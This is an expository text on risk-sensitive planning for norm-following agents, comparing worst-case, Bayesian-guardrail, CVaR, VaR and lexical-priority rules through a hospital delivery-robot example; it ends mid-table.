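Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argues that robust planning is often too conservative, because it can sacrifice performance in nearly all cases to improve a very unlikely one. An alternative is minimax regret, in which the agent measures how far each policy's expected performance falls short of the best achievable under each plausible model, then chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. A model in which every option is terrible then no longer dominates the decision, because the choice of policy makes little difference under that model.

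Rigter also notes that robust planning is neutral towards chance itself. That suits a policy that runs many times, because luck averages out. But if the robot knew that the ward's risk was exactly 1 in 1,000, a robust planner would take the ward as readily as one that minimises expected cost, and the earlier objection about the spread of outcomes would still apply.

### A committee of theories

A set of models with a sharp cutoff treats a barely plausible model the same as the best-supported one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the weight of the evidence to decide which models to include. They assume that one of the models is true, though nobody knows which. If all the models fit the data equally well, the highest probability of harm under any of them can't be lower than the true probability. In practice some models fit better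 than others, so the method drops those with too little support.

Each theory starts with a prior probability, and Bayes' rule updates it as data come in. The method then ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps is the bound, and a guardrail blocks any action whose bound is above a chosen limit. Here is an invented example with four theories:

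| Theory | Probability given the data | Share of the total so far | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

Averaging over all four theories gives a probability of harm of about 2.3%. With α = 0.05, the method keeps A, B and C, and the bound is 5%. With α = 0.01, it also keeps D, and the bound rises to 90%.

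Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every time step. This holds even when the agent's actions affect which data it sees. But the true theory must be among the candidates, and α may have to be tiny. With 1,024 theories that start out equally likely and a desired confidence of 95%, α has to be below about 0.00005.

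They prove a simpler result for data that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. After enough data, that prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm. In the example above, theory D has the largest product (0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018), so this version would also put the risk at 90%.

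They tested both versions on a simulated agent that chooses up to 25 times among ten actions with unknown average rewards. A reward above a certain level sets off an explosion that ends the run, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked nearly everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked little and the agent died often. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The simpler version was about as conservative as the other version with a low α.

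These results count against using the worst case as a practical rule, because the settings that came with a guarantee left the agent with little to do. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still imply that harmless actions are harmful. One idea they mention is to have a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

A limit on each action can also be too lax. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities let the agent die often when the limit was 10% per action. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death 25 times has a 93% chance of dying.

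The method has a clear advantage when data can't settle which theory is true. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the hospital's incident log records harm. As long as the log is accurate, both predict the same data, so no evidence can favour either. With a low enough α, the agent very probably keeps both. If the true theory also counts tampering with the log as harm, the agent can avoid tampering without having seen it happen. Theories can also disagree about what a norm means, such as whether a beep counts as an interruption.

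### A penalty for doubt

A milder approach adds a penalty for uncertainty to the ordinary penalty for violations. *Mechanical Conscience* defines the total penalty as Ψ + ρΩ, where Ψ is the violation penalty, Ω measures the agent's uncertainty about whether the action is admissible, and ρ is the weight given to that uncertainty. An admissible action still incurs a penalty until the agent is sure it is admissible. Because the uncertainty penalty is finite, a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

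Doubt is normally greatest when an action is equally likely to be admissible or forbidden, so the penalty for doubt falls as the action becomes more clearly forbidden. If the action is forbidden with probability 0.9, the penalty is only a fifth of its maximum, and Ψ has to rise by enough to make up for the reduction.

The paper also allows Ω to be the variance of the violation cost. For the hospital robot, the variance is 999 in the ward, about 4.1 in the lounge and 0 for waiting. If the expected cost stands in for Ψ, the robot chooses the ward for any ρ below about 0.001, the lounge for ρ between 0.001 and 1.95, and waiting for any higher ρ. Variance handles this case sensibly, but it also penalises costs that are lower than expected. Compare a policy that always costs 10 with one that costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. The second is never worse, but its variance is 25, so the agent prefers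 the first for any ρ above 0.2. The worst-case criterion avoids this mistake because it ranks the two equally.

The paper's experiments vary the penalty for ordinary violations and how agents interact, but none tests the penalty for uncertainty, so its practical value is unknown.

### When the worst case is a sensible guide

The argument for worst-case reasoning is strongest when the agent has a real opponent. Suppose a visitor wants the robot to injure someone so that he can claim compensation. The ward's risk of 1 in 1,000 comes from patients who were not trying to get hurt, so it doesn't apply to him. If he knows the robot's policy and can bring about the outcome he wants, the worst case is the correct prediction. Robust MDPs suit this situation because they are closely related to two-player games. But most hazards, such as a wet floor, don't respond to the robot's plans.

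Irreversible harm is a weaker argument for guarding against the worst case than it may seem. Because a death can't be undone, it should have a very high violation cost, but an agent that minimises expected cost can assign one too. Irreversibility also affects learning. A robot that underestimates how often it interrupts people can correct itself after a few trips, but one that underestimates how often it kills people finds out only after someone has died. This is a reason to start with a pessimistic estimate of the probability, but not to ignore the probability altogether.

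The argument from missing probabilities applies most widely. Rigter traces the robust approach to the economist Frank Knight's view of uncertainty, in which an agent may know what could happen without being able to say how likely it is. A designer can specify a set of models without assigning probabilities to them, and so doesn't need to invent probabilities when there is no basis for them. The philosopher John Rawls made a similar argument in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) for maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. He thought the rule reasonable under special conditions, when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives with outcomes that would be hard to accept.

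### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi attacked the rule in "Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?" (1975). In his example, a New Yorker can take a tedious, badly paid job at home or an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago, but she would have to fly to Chicago and the plane might crash. The worst outcome is death if she chooses Chicago and boredom if she chooses New York, so under maximin she should stay, however safe flying is. By the same reasoning, she could never cross a street. Harsanyi considered it irrational to base a decision entirely on such an unlikely event, and proposed maximising expected utility using the best probabilities available.

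The example also depends on which outcomes are counted. The New Yorker could be hit by a car and killed on her way to the tedious job. If that is counted, the worst outcome of both jobs is death, and maximin no longer ranks one above the other.

One reply is that the example falls outside the rule's scope. Rawls did not recommend maximin for everyday choices, and air travel has good accident statistics, so his first condition fails. It also fails for the robot in the ward. But on this reply, the rule applies only where probabilities are missing. Harsanyi denied that such cases exist, because a person can always assign subjective probabilities, even if only by treating the possibilities as equally likely. Such probabilities can be arbitrary, though. If the possibilities are "injury" and "no injury", an injury has a probability of 1/2, but splitting the first into "injury to a patient" and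 "injury to a visitor" raises it to 2/3.

A better reply is to take the worst case over models instead of outcomes. Suppose a fatal crash has a violation cost of 1,000,000, the tedious job has a cost of 10, and the data put the risk of a crash at no more than 1 in 5 million. The highest expected cost of flying is then 0.2, which is less than 10, so the New Yorker takes the job in Chicago. She is still cautious, because she uses the highest risk that the evidence allows, but a remote possibility no longer decides her choice by itself.

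This works better the more tightly the evidence limits the risk. If the New Yorker could rule out only risks above 1 in 10,000, the least favourable estimate of her loss from flying would be 100 and she would stay at home, much as the guardrail with a tiny α blocked nearly every action. Harsanyi's objection then applies again, unless she has some reason to take that risk seriously beyond being unable to rule it out.

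## Conditional value-at-risk: averaging over the worst outcomes

Minimising expected violation cost can give a rare injury little weight because it is averaged with thousands of harmless trips, while the worst-case criterion treats the injury as if it were certain. In *Risk-Aware Robotics*, Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) give the example of a rescue robot in a collapsed building. The robot may find no acceptable path through the rubble if it plans for the worst case, but may take a path that ends the mission if it plans for the average.

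Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is a compromise between expected cost and worst-case cost. The designer chooses a level α between 0 and 1, and the agent averages the cost over only the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, so α = 0.95 covers the worst 5%.

For each of the hospital robot's routes, the CVaR is the average cost of the costliest 500 out of 10,000 typical trips. In the ward, these are ten trips with an injury and 490 with no violation, so the CVaR is 10 × 1,000 / 500 = 20. In the lounge, practically all 500 involve an interruption, at a cost of 4, and the tiny risk of an injury adds about 0.002. Waiting always costs 10. To minimise CVaR, the robot therefore goes through the lounge. It would go through the ward if it minimised expected cost, and wait if it minimised the worst-case cost.

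At α = 0, the worst share is the whole distribution, and CVaR equals expected cost. As α approaches 1, CVaR approaches the highest possible cost. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, name 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the usual levels in finance. Many robotics papers use α for the size of the tail instead, so their α = 0.05 is α = 0.95 here.

### How often and how bad

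Banks long relied on a simpler measure, value-at-risk (VaR), which is the smallest cost that is not exceeded with probability at least α:

VaR_α(C) = min { z : P(C ≤ z) ≥ α }

At α = 0.95, VaR is 0 for the ward, 4 for the lounge and 10 for waiting, so a robot that minimises VaR takes the ward. VaR limits how often a bad violation happens but not how bad it is. The ward's VaR would still be 0 if an injury had a cost of a million, or if the robot injured someone on one trip in 20.

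Majumdar and Pavone give a starker example. A safe controller has costs of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A disastrous one has costs of 1, 1.99 and 10 billion with the same probabilities. At α = 0.7, the VaR is 2 for the safe controller and 1.99 for the disastrous one, so an agent that minimises VaR chooses the disastrous one. The CVaR is about 2.7 for the safe controller and about 6.7 billion for the disastrous one.

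Simeone (2026) explains this behaviour in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* by proving that minimising VaR amounts to guarding against the worst case within a set of outcomes that the agent chooses, provided the set's total probability is at least α. At α = 0.95, the agent can leave out outcomes with a total probability of up to 5%, and it does best to leave out the worst ones, which in the ward are the injuries.

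VaR is adequate for events that either happen or don't. Requiring a VaR of at most c is the same as requiring the cost to exceed c with probability at most 1 − α, which engineers call a chance constraint. That suits a norm like "do not hit the wall" if all collisions are about equally serious. When severity varies, a limit on CVaR is safer, and it also enforces the chance constraint because CVaR is never lower than VaR. Majumdar and Pavone report that banking regulators came to a similar view in 2014, when the Basel Committee replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

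### The minimisation formula

Computing CVaR from its definition means finding where the tail begins and then averaging beyond that point. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that does both at once:

CVaR_α(C) = min over z of [ z + E[max(C − z, 0)] / (1 − α) ]

z can be thought of as a reserve that the hospital sets aside before the trip. The reserve costs z whatever happens, and each unit of violation cost beyond it counts 1/(1 − α) times, or 20 times at α = 0.95. In the ward, the expected shortfall without a reserve is 1, for a total of 20. A reserve of 100 would reduce the expected shortfall only to 0.9, for a total of 118, so the hospital should set nothing aside. In the lounge, the total without a reserve is 20 × 2.0001 = 40.002. A reserve of 4 covers every interruption and reduces the total to 4.002. The best reserve is the VaR, so calculating the CVaR this way also gives the hospital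 the VaR.

The expression in brackets is convex in z, so a downhill search can't get stuck at a false minimum. Rockafellar and Uryasev also prove that one can minimise over the decision and z together, without first calculating each option's VaR. If the distribution is known only through simulated outcomes, the sample average replaces the expectation. For their investment portfolios, the problem then becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

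Their proofs assume costs that vary smoothly, but the robot's costs jump from 0 to 1,000. A later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers such cases. In the ward, the boundary of the tail falls among the trips without a violation, so averaging over all trips that cost at least the VaR gives 1, while averaging over only those that cost more gives 1,000. The correct calculation "splits the atom" of probability at the VaR, in the words of *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, counting just enough of it to fill the tail. The ward's tail is then 2% injuries and 98% trips without a violation, so the CVaR is 20.

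### The coherence axioms

In finance, Artzner and colleagues proposed four conditions in 1999 that any sensible risk measure should satisfy, and called measures that do so coherent. For norm violations, they are:

- Monotonicity: if one policy's violation cost is never higher than another's, whatever happens, its risk is not higher either.
- Translation invariance: adding a violation that is certain to happen, at a cost of c, raises the risk by exactly c.
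- Positive homogeneity: multiplying all violation costs by the same factor multiplies the risk by that factor.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two sets of violations together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Majumdar and Pavone defend these axioms for robots by imagining an agency that sets a deposit for each robot. The agency should not ask for a smaller deposit for a robot that does more damage than another in every kind of weather. If a robot is certain to incur an extra fee, its deposit should rise by that fee. Changing the currency should change only the units of the deposit. The deposit for two robots together should be no more than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other does badly.

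A penalty on variance violates monotonicity, which is why it could favour a policy that always costs 10 over one that costs either 0 or 10. VaR violates subadditivity. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4% chance of injuring someone today, and each injury costs 1,000. At α = 0.95, each robot has a VaR of 0, so an inspector who used VaR to check them one at a time would find no risk in either. But the chance of at least one injury is 7.84%, so their combined VaR is 1,000. Each robot's CVaR is 800, and their combined CVaR is 1,032, which is less than the sum of 1,600. Subadditivity is also useful for a single robot with several norms, because adding up the CVaRs of the separate norms may overstate the total risk but never understates it.

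Majumdar and Pavone add two axioms. The first is that risk should depend only on the distribution of the cost, not on which event leads to which cost. The second is that when two costs always rise and fall together, their combined risk should equal the sum of their risks, because neither offsets the other. CVaR satisfies the second axiom, so it assigns different risks to the two fleets of 10,000 robots that have the same expected cost. If the robots' risks are independent, the worst 5% of cases average about 17 injuries. If the risk comes from a shared software flaw, the average is 200.

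Expected cost and the worst case also satisfy these six axioms. According to a theorem that Majumdar and Pavone cite, the measures that satisfy all six are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. Coherence alone allows more measures, including entropic value-at-risk, which Akella and colleagues describe. It is more cautious than CVaR and replaces the tail average with a bound based on an exponential of the cost. At α = 0.95, this measure is about 530 for the ward and 220 for the lounge, so the robot would wait.

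The case for subadditivity is also weaker for norms than for deposits. Majumdar and Pavone question it for a humanoid robot that has to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target, because it must do both at once. The hospital robot likewise has to deliver on time and avoid injuries on the same trip, so diversification hardly applies. The inequality is still useful as a safe bound on the total.

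### An adversary with limited power

CVaR is also a kind of worst case. Like every coherent risk measure, it equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions, much as the robust criterion takes the worst case over possible tables of probabilities. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution in which no outcome is more than 1/(1 − α) times as likely as it was originally, or 20 times at α = 0.95.

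In the ward, the adversary raises the chance of an injury from 0.001 to 0.02. In the lounge, it raises the chance of an injury from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 500,000, then makes an interruption almost certain, which only requires doubling its probability. The expected cost becomes 20 in the ward and 4.002 in the lounge, the same values as before.

This explains why CVaR handles remote outcomes better than the worst-case criterion does. The 1 in 10 billion chance that late medicine kills a patient raised the worst-case violation of waiting from 10 to 2,000. It raises the CVaR by only about 0.000004, because the probability is still negligible after CVaR multiplies it by 20. Rounding the lounge's injury risk down to zero changes its CVaR by 0.002.

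Under the dual reading, CVaR also protects against wrong probability estimates. If every true probability is at most 20 times its estimate, the true expected cost can't be higher than the CVaR. But the factor is 20 whether a risk was measured over a million trips or guessed. The adversary also can't add an outcome that the model gives zero probability, so if the designer forgot that the robot could block a fire exit, no level of α below 1 would help.

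### A plan that reverses itself

A plan that minimises CVaR at the outset may no longer do so when re-evaluated partway through, whereas a plan that minimises expected cost remains optimal. Suppose α = 0.4, so that the robot averages over the worst 60% of outcomes. With probability 1/2, the lift is out of order and the medicine arrives late (cost 10). Otherwise the robot reaches a corridor, where it can either take a detour, with a small but certain delay (cost 2), or go straight on, with a 10% chance of interrupting two conversations (total cost 8).

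Before the trip, the broken lift accounts for 50 of the worst 60 percentage points of probability, at a cost of 10. If the robot plans to take the detour, the other 10 points have a cost of 2, so the CVaR is (0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.6 = 8.67. If it plans to go straight on, 5 of those points have a cost of 8 and 5 have no cost, so the CVaR is (0.5 × 10 + 0.05 × 8) / 0.6 = 9.0, and the detour is better. Once the robot is in the corridor, the detour has a CVaR of 2 and going straight on has a CVaR of 0.1 × 8 / 0.6 = 1.33. The robot now prefers to go straight on, even though it had anticipated this situation when it planned the detour.

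The robot reverses its choice because it becomes less cautious on arrival. At the start, only 10 of the corridor's 50 percentage points belong to the tail, so the robot judges the corridor by its worst 20% of outcomes. On arrival, it judges the corridor by its worst 60%. The reversal breaks the independence axiom of expected-utility theory, since adding the same chance of a broken lift to both options changes which one the robot prefers. An agent that minimises expected cost would go straight on in both cases.

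A robot that recalculates at every step would plan the detour, abandon it in the corridor and end up with a policy whose CVaR at the start was 9.0. Majumdar and Pavone describe another symptom, which is that a task can exceed a CVaR limit at the start even though it would meet the limit in every state the robot can reach after one step.

#### Committing in advance

The simplest remedy is to compute the policy once and stick to it. This is defensible if the hospital chose CVaR to control the total cost of a trip, because the detour does that best. But the robot then takes the detour because the lift might have been broken, even after finding that it works. Majumdar and Pavone hold that a decision should not depend on scenarios that can no longer occur. A fixed policy also suits robots poorly when they have to replan often as people move around them.

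#### Carrying the accumulated cost

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula can be used to compute such a plan. For any fixed z, the planner only has to minimise the expected amount by which the total cost exceeds z. That amount depends on the costs already incurred, so the planner adds them to the state. Ordinary dynamic programming then works again, and the planner repeats it for different values of z and keeps the best plan. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) traces this approach to several earlier papers, including one by Bäuerle and Ott from 2011.

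In the example, the best z is 2. The robot has incurred no cost when it reaches the corridor. The detour keeps the total cost within 2, while going straight on has a 0.1 probability of exceeding 2 by 6, for an expected excess of 0.6. The robot therefore still takes the detour, as long as it keeps z at 2. The method carries out the original plan reliably, but it doesn't remove the objection to that plan, because z still reflects the possibility that the lift would fail. The method also adds a continuous variable to the state, which slows planning.

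A popular alternative is to track the risk level. In the example, the agent would enter the corridor with α = 0.8. Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm of this kind in 2015, and many others adopted it, partly because a level always lies between 0 and 1, while costs can grow without limit. Hau and colleagues showed that it can miss the best policy no matter how finely the planner divides the levels. The method works for evaluating a fixed policy but not for choosing one, because the agent should settle on its policy before the adversary distributes the extra probability, and the algorithm lets the agent choose its actions afterwards. The algorithm can therefore report a lower risk than any real policy achieves.

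*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) describes a small MDP in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for all three initial risk levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, because it would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same risk level. A designer who changes α therefore can't always reuse the old solution.

#### Nesting the measure

The remaining remedy is to apply CVaR at every step, to the cost of that step plus the risk of everything after it:

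ρ(C₁ + ρ(C₂ + ρ(C₃ + …)))

The robot works backwards from the corridor, where going straight on has a risk of 1.33. At the start, the possible values are therefore 10 and 1.33, with equal probability, so the risk of going straight on is (0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 1.33) / 0.6 = 8.56. This is lower than the detour's risk of 8.67, so the robot plans to go straight on, and it keeps to that plan when it reaches the corridor.

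| | Detour | Straight on |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR before the trip | 8.67 | 9.00 |
| CVaR in the corridor | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Nested CVaR before the trip | 8.67 | 8.56 |

Majumdar and Pavone recommend nesting for decisions that unfold over time. Under mild conditions, any risk measure whose rankings don't reverse over time has this form. They concede that the result is hard to interpret. For example, the nested value here is 8.56, but the average cost of the worst 60% of trips is 9.0.

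A more serious problem is that nesting compounds caution at each step. Suppose a patient gets out of bed as the robot passes with probability 1/20, and the robot then hits him with probability 1/20. An injury happens on one trip in 400, so the CVaR at α = 0.95 is 0.0025 × 1,000 / 0.05 = 50. With nesting, the CVaR once the patient is up is 0.05 × 1,000 / 0.05 = 1,000. The same calculation for the first step gives 1,000 again, as if the injury were certain. An adversary who can multiply probabilities by 20 at each step can multiply them by 400 over two steps and by 8,000 over three. The result therefore also depends on how finely the designer divides time into steps, much as it did when Kasenberg and Scheutz counted violations by time step.

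For a delivery that ends within minutes, it is probably better to commit to a plan and track the accumulated cost in the state. The hospital knows what the number means, and an unnecessary detour harms nobody. Nesting suits agents that will replan anyway, provided the designer chooses a much lower α for each step.

### Choosing among equally good policies

CVaR does not depend on outcomes below the tail. At α = 0.95, a robot that interrupts somebody on every trip and one that does so on one trip in 20 both have a CVaR of 4. An agent that considers only CVaR has no reason to prefer the second robot's behavior.

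Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2022), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, point out that several policies can share the best CVaR. They propose choosing the one with the lowest expected cost, which gives CVaR lexical priority over expected cost. In their illustration, an agent that cares about the worst 10% of runs has a 10% chance of entering a branch that costs 10, so its CVaR is 10. In the other 90% of runs, it can do anything that is certain to keep the total cost at or below 10 without changing the CVaR. Chow and colleagues' algorithm minimises the worst case in those runs, which is needlessly cautious.

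The new method starts with the policy from Chow and colleagues' algorithm. The agent follows this policy until it reaches a point to which the adversary would assign zero probability, so the run can no longer make the tail worse. From then on, the agent minimises expected cost, using only actions that keep the cost so far plus the worst possible remaining cost at or below the VaR. The total cost of a run that switches therefore cannot exceed the VaR, so the switch does not raise the CVaR.

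Rigter and colleagues tested this on four tasks, with 20,000 runs per policy. In the inventory task, a shop decides ten times how much stock to buy without knowing demand, and a cost above 400 means a loss. In the betting game, a player starts with 5 units of money and has ten chances to bet, and the cost is 100 minus the final amount. In the treasure task, a submarine that sometimes drifts off course has 15 steps to reach a treasure, and more valuable treasures are further away. In the driving task, a car crosses Los Angeles, and the cost is the journey time in minutes, based on data from 263 traffic sensors. Each table cell gives the CVaR, then the expected cost.

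| Task | α | CVaR only | CVaR, then expected cost | Expected cost only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 0.98 | 386.5 / 286.2 | 386.9 / 250.4 | 416.4 / 235.6 |
| Inventory | 0.80 | 360.7 / 272.5 | 360.3 / 250.1 | 370.5 / 235.6 |
| Betting | 0.98 | 95.0 / 95.0 | 95.0 / 95.0 | 100.0 / 58.3 |
| Betting | 0.80 | 92.0 / 83.0 | 91.9 / 75.6 | 97.4 / 58.3 |
| Treasure | 0.98 | 502.3 / 402.7 | 503.0 / 352.1 | 575.0 / 315.2 |
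| Treasure | 0.80 | 422.3 / 349.5 | 422.8 / 340.1 | 453.1 / 315.2 |
| Driving | 0.98 | 210.2 / 167.4 | 211.2 / 164.1 | 316.0 / 120.2 |
| Driving | 0.80 | 172.1 / 134.1 | 171.6 / 132.8 | 217.9 / 120.2 |

The CVaRs of the two cautious methods differ by no more than sampling error would explain, and the new method usually has a clearly lower expected cost. At α = 0.98, it reduces the expected cost by about an eighth in the inventory and treasure tasks. In the betting game, the best policy at that level is never to bet, so the new method cannot lower the expected cost. At α = 0.80, a player who wins the jackpot can lose later bets without ending up in the tail, so the new method keeps betting after a jackpot, whereas the older one stops. Planning with the new method took 5% to 30% longer in three tasks and 150% longer in the inventory task.

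Breaking ties well saves only about three minutes in Los Angeles at α = 0.98. Caution raises the average journey there from 120 minutes to 164, but lowers the average of the worst 2% from 316 minutes to 211. Tie-breaking recovers little of the added time because most of it is needed to shorten those worst journeys.

Hau and colleagues' later result also weakens the claim that these policies have the best possible CVaR. Both cautious methods start from Chow and colleagues' algorithm, so if it missed a better policy, both methods would too, and the table would not show this. Breaking ties by expected cost is still sensible, because it doesn't make the starting policy's tail worse. Even this guarantee is approximate, because the planner estimates the VaR from simulated runs.

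### The choice of α

The axioms don't determine whether a designer should use a level of 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99, and changing the level can change the robot's route, so critics can fairly call the choice arbitrary. The level is still easier to discuss than most parameters. A hospital manager can understand "the average over the worst 1 in 20 trips", but would struggle to choose the right multiplier for a variance.

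A designer who dislikes a single sharp cut-off can average several levels and still satisfy all six axioms. Weighting α = 0 and α = 0.95 equally gives 10.5 for the ward, 3.0 for the lounge and 10 for waiting. Majumdar and Pavone also suggest learning the risk measure from human choices in the same kind of situation. This replaces an arbitrary number with an observed one, but people may be inconsistent about rare risks, and the people choosing may not be the ones who get hurt.

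It is harder to decide whether the level α should apply to single trips or to totals over many trips. If the hospital computes CVaR for each trip, the robot takes the lounge. If it instead computes CVaR for the total cost of 100,000 independent trips in a year, bad luck largely averages out. In the worst 5% of years, the ward has about 121 injuries, at a cost of 121,000, while the lounge has a total cost of about 201,000, nearly all of it from interruptions. The robot now takes the ward, even though α and the costs assigned to each outcome are the same.

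Whether to apply CVaR to each trip or to the yearly total depends on who bears the risk. An insurer that pays for all the injuries can reasonably look at the yearly total. A patient who is hurt does not benefit from the thousands of trips on which other patients were safe, which is a good reason to apply CVaR to each trip. But this reason has limits, because the people who are interrupted also bear that burden individually, and there are 50,000 interruptions a year.

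### Estimating the tail

CVaR depends most on the outcomes that an agent has seen least often. At α = 0.95, only 50 of 1,000 recorded trips belong to the tail. If the robot has made 1,000 trips through the ward, there is a 37% chance that it has injured nobody, and the hospital would then estimate the ward's CVaR as 0 instead of 20. With one injury the estimate would be correct, and with two it would be 40. An estimate of expected cost is off by the same proportion, but a record with no injuries would not change the robot's choice under that criterion, since it takes the ward anyway. Under CVaR, the same record would lead the robot to choose the ward when it should choose the lounge.

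*Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* notes that estimates from samples converge to the true CVaR, but this does not establish how quickly they converge. After 5,000 trips, the chance of having seen no injury in the ward is below 1%. A hospital could run that many trips within a year, but it should not let the robot injure several patients to measure the risk.

Simulation avoids the injuries, but the simulated tail is only as good as the modeller's assumptions. Los Angeles has plenty of traffic data, yet Rigter and colleagues still raised the probability of the slowest freeway journeys by a random amount to represent rare traffic jams. The cautious routes in their results are therefore partly a response to jams the researchers added by hand. Rigter acknowledges that the method makes the strong assumption that the MDP is known exactly.

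One reply is that the agent often needs only a rough bound on the risk. The lounge is better than waiting as long as its risk of injury is below about 3 in 10,000, so the agent doesn't need to verify that the risk is 1 in 10 million. About 10,000 trips without an injury would show with 95% confidence that the risk is below that threshold, while measuring the risk itself would take tens of millions of trips.

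Another reply is to combine CVaR with the worst case over models. Simeone warns that an agent with limited data generally does worse if it treats its estimates as the truth. It can instead compute the CVaR under every plausible table of probabilities and use the highest. In the earlier example, the risk was up to 1 in 500 for each bay of the ward and up to 1 in a million for the lounge. The highest CVaR is then about 80 for the ward and 4.02 for the lounge, compared with 10 for waiting. The robot still chooses the lounge, as it did with the best estimates, even though the risk may be four times as high as estimated for the ward and ten times as high for the lounge.

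## When remote risks to a high-priority norm paralyse the agent

Expected cost, the worst case and CVaR all used a scale on which one injury counts as much as 250 interruptions. A hospital that rejects this weighting can give "do not injure people" lexical priority over its other two norms. The robot then compares injury risks first and considers the other norms only when those risks are exactly equal.

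| Policy | Probability of injury | Expected cost of interruptions and lateness |
|---|---|---|
| Ward route | 0.001 | 0 |
| Lounge route | 0.0000001 | 2 |
| Waiting | 0 | 10 |

The robot waits because waiting has the lowest probability of injury. The hospital meant it to wait only until the way was clear, but however empty the lounge looks, somebody could be lying behind the sofa. As long as the chance of that is above zero, this rule keeps the robot waiting, and the medicine never arrives. Under expected cost, the robot would prefer waiting to going through the lounge only if the hospital raised the cost of an injury from 1,000 to more than 80 million.

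### Zero tolerance and certainty

Philosophers call this the problem of risk. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, traces it to Robert Nozick's 1974 discussion of natural rights and lists many critics who have since used it to argue against rights, contractualism and absolute prohibitions in general.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives a version of the problem that covers every theory with a lexical order. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, whatever good it might do. That settles what a court should do if it is certain that the defendant is innocent, but not what it should do if the defendant is innocent with probability p.

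One answer is zero tolerance, which forbids the act whenever p is above zero. No court could then punish anyone, because no verdict is beyond all possible doubt. An absolute duty to keep promises would forbid even more, because anything someone does today has some chance of breaking a promise they made years ago and have forgotten.

At the opposite extreme, the prohibition binds only when p, the probability of violating it, is exactly 1. Courts can then continue to operate, but the prohibition almost never applies, because hardly anything is certain. The hospital robot could weigh injury against its other concerns on every trip, and accept even a 99.9% chance of hurting someone if enough deliveries depended on it.

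The same dilemma affects theories that give priority to a good instead of a prohibition. Huemer's example is Derek Parfit's suggestion that no amount of lesser benefits could make up for losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose a donor can fund either an art school or a charity for people whose lives are barely worth living. Nearly anyone might produce a masterpiece if paid to try for long enough, so under zero tolerance all charitable money should go to art. If only certainty counts, no charitable money should go to art, because no grant is certain to produce a masterpiece.

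A designer could make the prohibition apply only above some threshold probability of violation between 0 and 1, but two acts that each fall below the threshold can together exceed it. Huemer instead drops lexical priority and multiplies a finite weight by the probability of a violation, as expected violation cost does. He argues that the weight can be large enough that rights and justice give way only in extreme circumstances, and he doubts that there is evidence for anything stronger. Absolutists can cite as evidence their conviction that no number of interrupted conversations would justify injuring a patient. But that conviction is about injuries that are certain to happen, and Huemer challenges absolutists to say what it implies when an injury is only possible.

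### Three ways to get stuck

"Paralysis" covers three failures that need different repairs.

No action is permissible when an agent's rule checks each action separately against a fixed risk limit and every available action exceeds it. Under zero tolerance the limit is zero, so this happens whenever every action, including waiting, has some chance of breaking the norm. If the hospital counts the 1 in 10 billion chance of a death from late medicine as a risk of injury, the robot is not permitted to go or to stay.

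Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* shows that if a rule of this type permits some risks and forbids others, it also cannot always favour the less wrongful of two otherwise equal acts. Zero tolerance forbids entering either the ward or the lounge, although an injury is 10,000 times less likely in the lounge, so a robot that has to go through one of them cannot use the rule to choose.

An agent may instead choose inaction every time. This can happen when its rule is to pick the action least likely to break the top norm. Such a rule always permits at least one action, but the agent is stuck if inaction is the least risky choice in every situation it reaches. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, quotes Shelly Kagan's description of people under such a rule, who have to stay "huddled in the corner, not daring to move". Designers can cause this failure by accident if they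 model waiting as leading only to lateness, because inaction then has an injury risk of exactly zero, which no real movement can match.

Modelling the harm of waiting can get the robot moving, but then its two lower norms may have no influence on it. Suppose late medicine kills a patient with probability 1 in 1 million. The lounge, at 1 in 10 million, is now the safest option, so the robot sets off. If sounding an alarm all the way would reduce the risk by another 1 in a trillion, the robot would do so and interrupt everyone on the floor. It considers interruptions only when two injury risks are exactly equal, and estimated probabilities almost never are.

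| Chance that late medicine kills a patient | Rule that forbids any risk of injury | Rule that picks the lowest risk of injury |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wait | Wait |
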